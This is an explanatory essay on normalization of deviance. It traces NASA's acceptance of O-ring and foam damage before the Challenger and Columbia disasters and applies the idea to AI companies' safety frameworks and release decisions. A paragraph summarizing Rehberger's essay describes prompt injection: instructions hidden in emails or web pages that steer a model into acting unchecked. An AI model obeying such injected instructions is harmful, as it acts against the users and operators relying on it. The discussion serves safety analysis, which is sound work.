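# Normalization of Deviance in AI Safety Teams

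## The concept and the work of AI safety teams

Normalization of deviance occurs when people in an organization gradually come to treat repeated departures from a standard as acceptable because none has yet ended in disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with seals its engineers knew were flawed. Researchers have since found the same process in hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants, and some have recently looked for it at companies that build artificial intelligence.

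Those companies employ safety teams to find out whether a new model is dangerous before the public can use it. The teams follow written rules and repeat much the same checks with every model, and releases usually cause no visible harm. These conditions make normalization possible but do not show that it has happened.

### A café refrigerator

Suppose a café owner tapes a card to the refrigerator saying to throw the food out if the thermometer shows more than 5 °C at the morning check. This rule is the *standard*, a written or settled requirement that work must meet before it goes ahead. One morning the thermometer shows 6 °C. Serving the food anyway would be a *departure*, a single instance of work that falls short of the standard. The cook phones the owner, who considers the price of the food and the one-degree difference and agrees to serve it this once. No customer falls ill. The owner's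 formal decision to go ahead with the requirement unmet is a *waiver*.

A week later the thermometer shows 6 again, and the cook does not phone, because 6 was fine last time. In July it shows 7. The cook now asks whether 7 is much worse than 6, and it isn't. In August a new cook starts. The card on the door still has a 5 on it, but the others explain that the refrigerator "runs at 7" and that you call the owner if it gets to 9.

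Over the summer, the café's *baseline*, the level of practice against which people judge whether the next step is acceptable, moved from 5 °C to 7 °C. That two-degree change is the *drift*. Nobody in the café decided that food kept at 7 °C is safe to serve. Each decision was small and had a reason, and each time the cook compared the reading with the last one that had turned out fine instead of with the card. A visitor who read the card and then the thermometer would notice the difference at once. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, makes this point in its summary of Vaughan's theory, which says that outsiders see deviance that insiders have grown too used to notice.

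### What the term leaves out

Normalization of deviance is different from conscious rule-breaking. A cook who sees 8 °C and writes 5 in the log is lying, not normalizing deviance. Vaughan expected to find conscious rule-breaking at NASA. The official inquiry seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making structure. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. It matters because a search for liars will find nothing in an organization where everyone sincerely believes the work is good enough.

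A single bad decision doesn't establish a norm either. Suppose a power cut warms the refrigerator to 14 °C overnight, and the owner serves the food anyway because a wedding party is due at noon. People may get very sick, but the next morning the cooks go back to checking for 5 °C. Normalization requires repeated departures from the rule, and the earlier ones must have ended well.

An openly argued change of policy is harder to tell apart from drift. If the owner learns from a food inspector that 7 °C is safe for everything in this refrigerator, crosses out the 5, and signs and dates the new number, anyone can compare the old rule with the new one and dispute the reason. AI companies often revise their safety policies in this way. Anthropic (2026), for instance, published some of its reasoning alongside the new text when it replaced its policy in February 2026. An open revision may still be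 a bad one, and it is still drift if the owner writes 7 on the card only because the refrigerator has been running at 7 all summer.

### From trained model to release

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to the card is the *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework is meant to settle the rules before the company has a particular model with a launch date and revenue at stake. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

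Three frameworks come up most often:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026, pairs each threshold with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, with a High and a Critical threshold for each.
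- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and the security and deployment measures that should follow when a model reaches one.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 version is still a good guide to what safety staff do, because OpenAI sets out the steps there in some detail.

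Staff first test the model for dangerous abilities. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, they use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). For biological weapons, the questions range from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. If the advisers who read the results want more evidence, they can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model's abilities.

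Staff then compare the results with the thresholds. For each automated test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not, or needs more study. The committee follows no mechanical rule and weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after earlier thinking only that it might. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

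If a model has crossed a threshold, staff have to show that the safeguards are good enough. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, either on its own or in the hands of a malicious user, match each with a safeguard, and test the safeguard. For example, a company that relies on the model to refuse harmful requests will have people try to get it to comply. A Safeguards Report records the evidence and the remaining risk. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development, so the work can start before training ends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly divides the job into research, internal use, and public release.

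Outsiders learn about this work mainly from the *system card*, also called a model card, in which the developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, a card usually covers the threats the company considered, the test results and the safeguards in place. OpenAI has also committed to publishing its reasons for each major deployment, with any redactions it considers necessary. Readers can compare a card with the framework and with the previous model's card. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it judges the overall risk and explains why it believes the benefits justify continuing.

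The safety staff's last task is to advise on release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

### Who decides

Executives make the decision; at OpenAI, this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation; OpenAI wrote into the framework that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the executives and, according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major model releases. The board can reverse a decision. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024) that the committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns.

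At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Experts inside the company draft the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The two officers then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose.

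The people who run the tests do not make the final decision about what is good enough. They still influence the baseline through what they choose to test and how they describe borderline results, and executives influence it whenever they accept or overrule a recommendation. Drift at an AI company would probably involve both groups, so looking for it only in the safety team would be too narrow. Even whether the team exists can be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

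### What a departure would look like

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several small departures from it, which it lists in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, and lengthened the testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

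The three-day delay was a small first breach, like the café's first reading of 6 °C. It would become normalization if the next round ran three weeks late and staff cited the earlier delay to justify it. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and changed the rule publicly, so this was an open revision, whether or not the longer interval is a good idea.

Thresholds leave more room for argument. For example, a company might treat a score of 50 on a hacking test as a sign of danger, and a new model might score 52. The reviewers find that some of the tasks were unrealistically easy, and the company releases the model with its existing safeguards. The reviewers may well be right. The problem starts when the next model scores 57 and they compare it with the one that scored 52 and did no harm. When the final decision rests on judgment, an outsider may not be able to tell whether releasing the first model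 departed from the company's standard. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty in February 2026. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but it added that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In documents, a departure might be a system card published weeks after the model, one that omits a test the company reported last time, or one that describes a monitoring system that in fact covers only part of the model's use. Anthropic has a rule relevant to the last problem. It commits either to keep its practice consistent with the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations. The writer of the next card will probably start from the previous one, so a gap that drew no complaint can easily stay in the template.

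### Rehberger's essay on AI products

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that build products on language models. A model's output is unpredictable and sometimes wrong, and an attacker can steer it by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, an attack called prompt injection. It is therefore risky to let the output trigger anything important without a check, but according to Rehberger, more and more systems do. Because this usually goes well, vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time", and mistake the lack of a successful attack for real security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted the essay's main passage with approval and worried that without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm from prompt injection,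 perhaps nobody will care.

Rehberger describes the same reasoning as in the café, but the people are product engineers and their customers, and the standard is a general maxim of computer security that a program should not act on untrusted input. A company may never have adopted that maxim as its own rule. If a vendor let its product act unchecked from the first day, it has a low standard, but its practice has not drifted. A safety team, by contrast, works under a dated policy, so its practice can be compared with that policy.

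The two groups also learn from different kinds of experience. A product may run thousands of times a day on the same model, so a long period without incidents is some evidence about that product's safety, though a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Safety staff see far fewer releases, each of a new and usually more capable model, so one release without incidents is weaker evidence about the next.

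## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

Vaughan developed the concept from the history of a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. NASA and its contractor documented the joint extensively, and the Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, published much of that record in 1986. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* gives dates and measurements for nearly nine years of decisions, so a reader can trace the gradual change in what NASA accepted.

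### The joint and its two standards

Each of the shuttle's two boosters held its solid fuel in four steel cases stacked end to end. The cases met at field joints, where the rim of one case fitted into a groove in the rim of the next and two thin rubber O-rings closed the gap. Putty on the inner side shielded the rubber from the heat of the burning fuel. Engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it would seal the gap instead. A joint in the nozzle at the bottom of each booster had a similar pair of rings.

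The contractor, Morton Thiokol of Utah, had based its booster on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. In the Titan's joints, tightly fitting insulation held back the gas, and the single O-ring was not meant to take the main force of the pressure. The shuttle's joints had only putty in front of the O-rings, which left the rings to take that force.

The joint had to meet two standards. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them, so the acceptable amount of erosion was zero. NASA also required most flight systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely if one part failed, so the joint's secondary O-ring had to seal if the primary failed.

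### How the joint lost its backup

The fail-safe standard was the first to be relaxed. In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, a little over a millimeter, although engineers had expected the pressure to tighten it. A gap that size could leave the secondary ring out of contact with the metal it was supposed to press against. Thiokol reported the result, decided that it would not cause significant problems, and scheduled no further tests to check that conclusion.

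Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted memos in January 1978 and January 1979 that warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as a critical item, rated "1R", meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but the joint had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the pressure in the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum. New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup, a secondary O-ring, stopped working at that point, and in December they changed the rating to "1", meaning that the joint had no backup. The joint now clearly failed the fail-safe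 requirement. On March 28, 1983, Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed a waiver, and the next shuttle flew a week later. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that shuttle fly, but Weeks denied it.

Weeks recalled that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, had assumed that both seals would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. The waiver had formally recorded the loss of the backup, but documents at Marshall and Thiokol went on listing the joint as 1R long afterward, and the people who relied on the joint still believed that they had a backup.

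### Vaughan's five steps

The standard of zero erosion wore away more gradually. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps that NASA repeated as the damage continued. The shuttle flight of February 1984 set off one complete round:

1. *A signal of danger appears.* Inspectors found that hot gas had eroded the primary rings in two joints. One ring had a charred patch an inch long and up to 0.050 inch deep.
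2. *An official act acknowledges the danger.* Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem in its own system.
3. *Engineers review the evidence.* They calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still held a seal.
4. *An official act accepts the risk.* On March 30, 1984, the headquarters review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
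5. *The shuttle launches.* It flew on April 6 and came back with erosion in a nozzle joint and signs of heat in a field joint, so the cycle could begin again.

Before this round, the design allowed no erosion. Afterward, reviewers asked whether the erosion was likely to stay under 0.090 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, later agreed that this limit was only about 5 percent below the depth shown to be safe in the laboratory test. Columbia Magazine points out that nobody could watch the rings during a flight, so engineers learned about each problem only after the shuttle returned.

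The table follows the main rounds in the commission's record.

| Flight | Signal | Review | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring in a field joint, the first erosion in flight | Thiokol suspected holes in the putty; the headquarters review for the next flight did not discuss the damage | A burned ring, with no entry in Marshall's tracking system |
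| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Engineers compared a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch with the laboratory limit of 0.095 | Some erosion of the primary ring |
| January 1985 | Gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the damage consistent with earlier flights | Gas passing a primary ring, on the grounds that exposure was short and a backup existed |
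| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; the secondary lost 0.032 inch | Engineers blamed a leak test at too low a pressure | Continued flights, each under a waiver |
| October 1985 | Gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints | The headquarters review for the next flight did not mention it | The same damage, without comment |

The first O-ring burn in a field joint, in 1981, was also the deepest that anyone found in one. But NASA came to tolerate more kinds of damage: first a scorched primary ring, then gas getting past one, then damage to the ring behind it. Vaughan told Retro Report, in *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

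In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall a long analysis of the January damage. Thiokol warned that cold weather had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the analysis reached headquarters, Marshall had cut an 18-page briefing to a single chart that did not mention temperature. In the chart, Marshall cited the review of March 1984 in support and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", though the redundancy was a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982.

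The damage from April 1985 was too great for this reasoning. Engineers had by then lowered their estimate of the worst possible erosion to 0.070 inch, and the nozzle ring had eroded by more than twice that. They concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that putty had hidden the fault during the leak test, so the remedy was to test at higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Another member suggested that NASA had loosened its criteria for flight as the erosion increased. Mulloy asked whether this referred to the April flight, and then agreed.

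Both organizations understood that the remedy could also lead to ring damage. In the leak test, workers pumped air into the space between the two rings, and at high pressure the air blew holes in the putty. In flight, hot gas shot through the holes and burned the rubber. Before 1984, with the test at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, NASA had found damage in a field joint on only one of nine flights. After it raised the pressure to 200, more than half the flights had such damage. Managers kept the higher pressure because it would expose a ring that could not seal at all. Because they expected some erosion as a side effect of a safety check, it was harder to see as a warning.

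### The launch constraint

In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle because of the April damage. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He took the constraint to mean checking before each flight that the latest damage was "within our experience base". NASA's rules also required Marshall to tell the program's senior managers about any constraint, but those managers apparently did not know about this one.

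Meanwhile, evidence was growing that cold weather impaired the seals. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint does at ignition. At 100°F (38 °C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24 °C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10 °C) it had still not sprung back after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. On July 31 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

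In August Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion. They urged faster work on a solution but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission later concluded that this briefing alone gave enough evidence to require corrective action before the next launch. Thiokol set up a task force. In October one of Thiokol's managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" because colleagues kept delaying the task force's work.

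In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's engineering director wanted old items off the list. Mulloy said that Marshall rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Challenger launched five days later, after a readiness review that had not mentioned the O-rings.

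### The evening before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted 26°F (−3 °C) at the launch pad for the next morning. The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, for which Thiokol estimated an O-ring temperature of 53°F (12 °C). Engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the forecast by telephone on the evening of the 27th.

Thiokol's engineers worried that in cold weather the primary ring might fail too late for the secondary to help, because cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. The secondary could still seal if the primary failed within 0.17 seconds of ignition. After that, the joint was opening and the chance of a seal fell quickly. Boisjoly compared sealing with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

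Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings in October, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, and much blacker soot, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* in the *Los Angeles Times*.

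The argument about October relied on comparing the flights with damage, which had taken place at all sorts of temperatures. Nobody had compared them with the flights without damage until the Rogers Commission did. It found that the O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The sample was small and 26°F was far outside its range, but the pattern supported the engineers.

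Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Others remembered him saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy did not deny saying something like it, but told the commission the quotation was out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

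The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their sketches and photographs again until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

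Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready. This time, Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", a reversal he noticed only days later. The engineers could not prove this because they had no flights or full tests in such cold. If Marshall had asked for proof of safety, the same lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

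Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). A field joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people aboard died. The officials who made the final launch decision had not heard of Thiokol's objections. Vaughan attributes this partly to structural secrecy, the way hierarchy and divided work can keep warnings from people who could act on them.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

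Many people concluded that the managers had known the danger and taken a chance to keep to the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Commissioner Richard Feynman compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, saying that NASA lowered its standards a little each time the shuttle returned because it had got away with the risk.

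The testimony of Boisjoly and Allan McDonald is the best evidence for this view. Boisjoly had warned of the danger in writing six months earlier and felt that the managers were under great pressure to launch. McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster work, was at the launch site that night. He asked Mulloy and another Marshall manager how NASA could fly below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed the motor was qualified. He also warned them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

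Thiokol also had money at stake. A case study by the Online Ethics Center suggests that its managers feared losing their position as sole supplier of the boosters. That fear could also have made them more cautious, because Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to his thinking, though he would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

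After studying the documents and 160 interviews, Vaughan concluded that nobody broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book. The managers were following NASA's norms, which had come to include accepting damaged O-rings.

Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes how the warnings looked as they arrived. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and engineers thought they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to return, such as the record cold of January 1985. Eventually damage was so frequent that it became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Vaughan also notes that NASA always stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened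 the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, which managers presumably would not have done if they had put the schedule above everything.

The engineers who objected in January 1986 had earlier accepted the damage themselves. Boisjoly told the commission that the secondary ring's ability to seal in the first moments had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. McDonald had signed the December 1985 request to close the O-ring problem. They were not gambling, and the managers were not necessarily gambling either. The two groups differed that night over whether the cold made the old reasoning invalid.

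Marshall broke NASA's reporting requirements by keeping the launch constraint from the program's senior managers, so the claim that nobody broke a rule goes too far. Mulloy said he didn't tell them about the telephone conference because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so he had nothing to waive. It sounds more like he was applying procedures narrowly than hiding a known danger, but the commission was right to find the practice unsafe.

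Normalization explains the nine years better than a gamble does. It explains why so many people in two organizations, including the eventual dissenters, approved flights with damaged seals, and why they relied on a backup that NASA's documents had ruled out. It explains less about the final evening, when Thiokol's engineers refused to stretch the baseline again and four managers overruled them after pressure from a customer. Even then, Marshall argued from the accepted reasoning of earlier flights, and no testimony shows that a manager expected the joint to fail. The two explanations also overlap. Vaughan agrees that NASA was under *production pressure*, the influence of schedules, budgets and competitors on decisions about safety, but thinks that this pressure had shaped what people considered normal long before that night. Managers who "should have known" may be at fault even if they believed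 that the shuttle was safe.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing, opening a hole in the heat shield. The shuttle broke up during reentry, killing seven more astronauts.

The shuttle's design allowed for neither falling foam nor burning O-rings. Yet foam had damaged the shuttle on 79 of 113 flights, according to Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a repair job between missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that the histories of foam and O-rings followed the same path. After the first incident, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and later incidents seemed to confirm it. The board compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched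 to hold ever larger departures from the design.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. NASA had classed earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank as anomalies, but managers gave this one a lower status. They set a deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the goal of finishing a section of the International Space Station on time had encouraged them to keep flying. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*, a senior NASA manager said a few days after the accident that the strike on Columbia had caused no great alarm because it was not "out of family" with earlier problems. NASA formally used "in family" to describe an anomaly within past experience.

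While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers worried about the strike and asked for military images of the wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images first. Like Thiokol's engineers, they had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but they could not do so without the images.

The board found no increasingly urgent memos about foam like those that Ray, Boisjoly and others had written about the O-rings. The claim that NASA knowingly gambled is therefore even weaker for Columbia, because the belief that foam was harmless had gone almost unchallenged before the last flight. The board also rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette for both accidents. It argued that players know they may die, whereas NASA's staff had judged each flight separately and found it safe.

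The board gave organizational causes as much weight as the foam. It blamed NASA, and also the White House and Congress for setting ambitious goals and then restricting the money, but it still held individuals responsible for their actions. NASA had made many changes after Challenger, but later budget cuts had undone some of them, and safety staff again depended on the program they were supposed to check. The board warned that another accident was likely unless NASA corrected these flaws.

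Vaughan worked for the board as a researcher and writer, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But the foam strikes, the lowered classification and the missed deadlines are documented. They show that NASA's managers in 2003, who all knew what had happened to Challenger, still accepted a different kind of damage in much the same way.

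## Why each small departure looks acceptable

By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times and returned safely each time. Managers who wanted to keep flying with imperfect seals could cite that record as real evidence, but a short calculation shows roughly how little it proved.

### What 24 safe flights prove

Suppose that every flight has the same chance of disaster, p, and that the result of one flight has no effect on the next. The chance that a single flight goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n flights in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of safe flights takes a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

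p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 11.7 percent. If a shuttle had been lost on one flight in every eight or nine, on average, the program would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record up to Challenger. The true risk may have been much lower, and engineers also had tests and calculations, but the flight record alone could not rule out a risk that high.

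The bound falls slowly, to 26 percent after ten safe flights and 3 percent after a hundred, and it takes 299 to get below 1 percent. The 24th safe flight lowered it from 12.2 percent to 11.7. Someone who knew only the shuttle's landing record should have felt only slightly safer after that flight.

The formula also assumes that all the flights had the same conditions, but Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier flight. Only four of the 24 earlier flights had launched with O-rings at 63°F (17 °C) or below, and four safe flights give a bound of 53 percent. None had launched with joints anywhere near 31°F, so the formula gives no bound for that temperature. The café cook makes the same mistake by taking safe days at 6 °C as evidence about 7 °C.

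### Quiet releases of AI models

An AI company that has released five models without a disaster could put n = 5 into the formula and get an upper bound of 45 percent on the chance of disaster per release. Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes repeated trials of the same thing. The shuttle's design stayed roughly constant from one flight to the next, but each AI model is new. If a model has a new ability, the earlier releases did not test the dangers that come with it.

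Earlier releases that caused no harm are some evidence that the next one will be safe. Companies reuse training methods and safeguards, and somebody would probably have noticed if these were hopeless. But some safeguards may never have been tested. Suppose a company relies on its models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If the models know too little to help an attacker, nobody is harmed even if the refusals fail. The refusals aren't really tested until a model knows enough to help.

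Everyone could see that Challenger had broken up, but some harms from AI would be harder to detect. A person who gets useful help with a weapon may not act on it for years, and an intruder who copies a model's files may leave no trace that anyone notices. If harm comes to light in only a fraction d of the cases where it occurs, a run of clean releases limits only the rate of *visible* harm, p × d, so the bound on p is the old one divided by d. With 24 clean releases, the bound rises from 11.7 percent to about 23 percent if half of all harms are visible, and to 47 percent if only a quarter are. Nobody knows the value of d for AI, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a year without visible harm as evidence of safety.

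### Near misses

Counting flights only as safe or lost also discards information. On seven of the 24 shuttle flights, heat damaged the O-rings in the field joints. The April 1985 flight, when the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, was a clear *near miss*, an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. Engineers should have seen it as closer to a failure than to a success.

People tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss in which chance had helped to avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed. The participants included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors.

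In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than participants who didn't. They concluded that a lower estimate of the danger did not fully explain this choice. People with near-miss information felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it a little would be rational if a hazard had come and gone several times without a loss, just as the bound fell by half a point after the 24th flight.

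A safety team's written risk estimate can stay the same from one release to the next while the people who sign it become more comfortable with the risk. An outsider who compares the two documents would not see that change.

How people describe a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that near misses reduce caution when people interpret them as disasters that did not happen. Thiokol and Marshall treated the January 1985 leak in roughly this way when they stressed the short exposure and the backup ring. They could have described the same leak as hot gas coming within one ring of destroying the shuttle.

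*Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, overstates the research on this point by calling it "unequivocal". Much of the work comes from a small group of collaborators, and a related result is in doubt. A 2010 experiment found that people judge how ethical a decision was partly by whether it happened to turn out well, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports that the main preregistered analysis did not find the effect again. The experiment measured ratings of ethics, not feelings of risk, so this doesn't refute Dillon and Tinsley, but it is a reason to repeat their studies independently.

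### Ten cuts of 10 percent

A departure that ends well also becomes the standard for judging the next one. Suppose a company gives its safety staff 60 days to test a new model, then shortens the period by 10 percent with each release. After ten cuts, staff have about 21 days (60 × 0.9^10).

| Cut | Test period (days) | Loss against the previous release | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
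| 1st | 54.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 48.6 | 10% | 19% |
| 3rd | 43.7 | 10% | 27% |
| 5th | 35.4 | 10% | 41% |
| 10th | 20.9 | 10% | 65% |

Staff have lost almost two-thirds of their time, though no single cut was larger than 10 percent. Later cuts even look gentler, because the first takes away six days and the tenth a little over two.

Now suppose the company has a rule that someone senior must approve any loss of more than 20 percent. If staff compare each test period with the previous one, the company could make thirty cuts, ending with two and a half days of testing, without ever needing approval. If they compare each period with the original 60 days instead, the third cut needs approval. The original 60 days are a *fixed reference*, an unchanging copy of the original standard against which people compare every later decision.

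Comparing each release with the last one is reasonable, because the last release is the most recent evidence of what works, and the person who first wrote down 60 days may have been guessing. Staff may also have learned to test faster. If new software lets them do in 21 days what used to take 60, the company has lost nothing. A fixed reference can't settle whether a cut is justified, but it starts the debate after a loss of 16 days, rather than after 39 or never.

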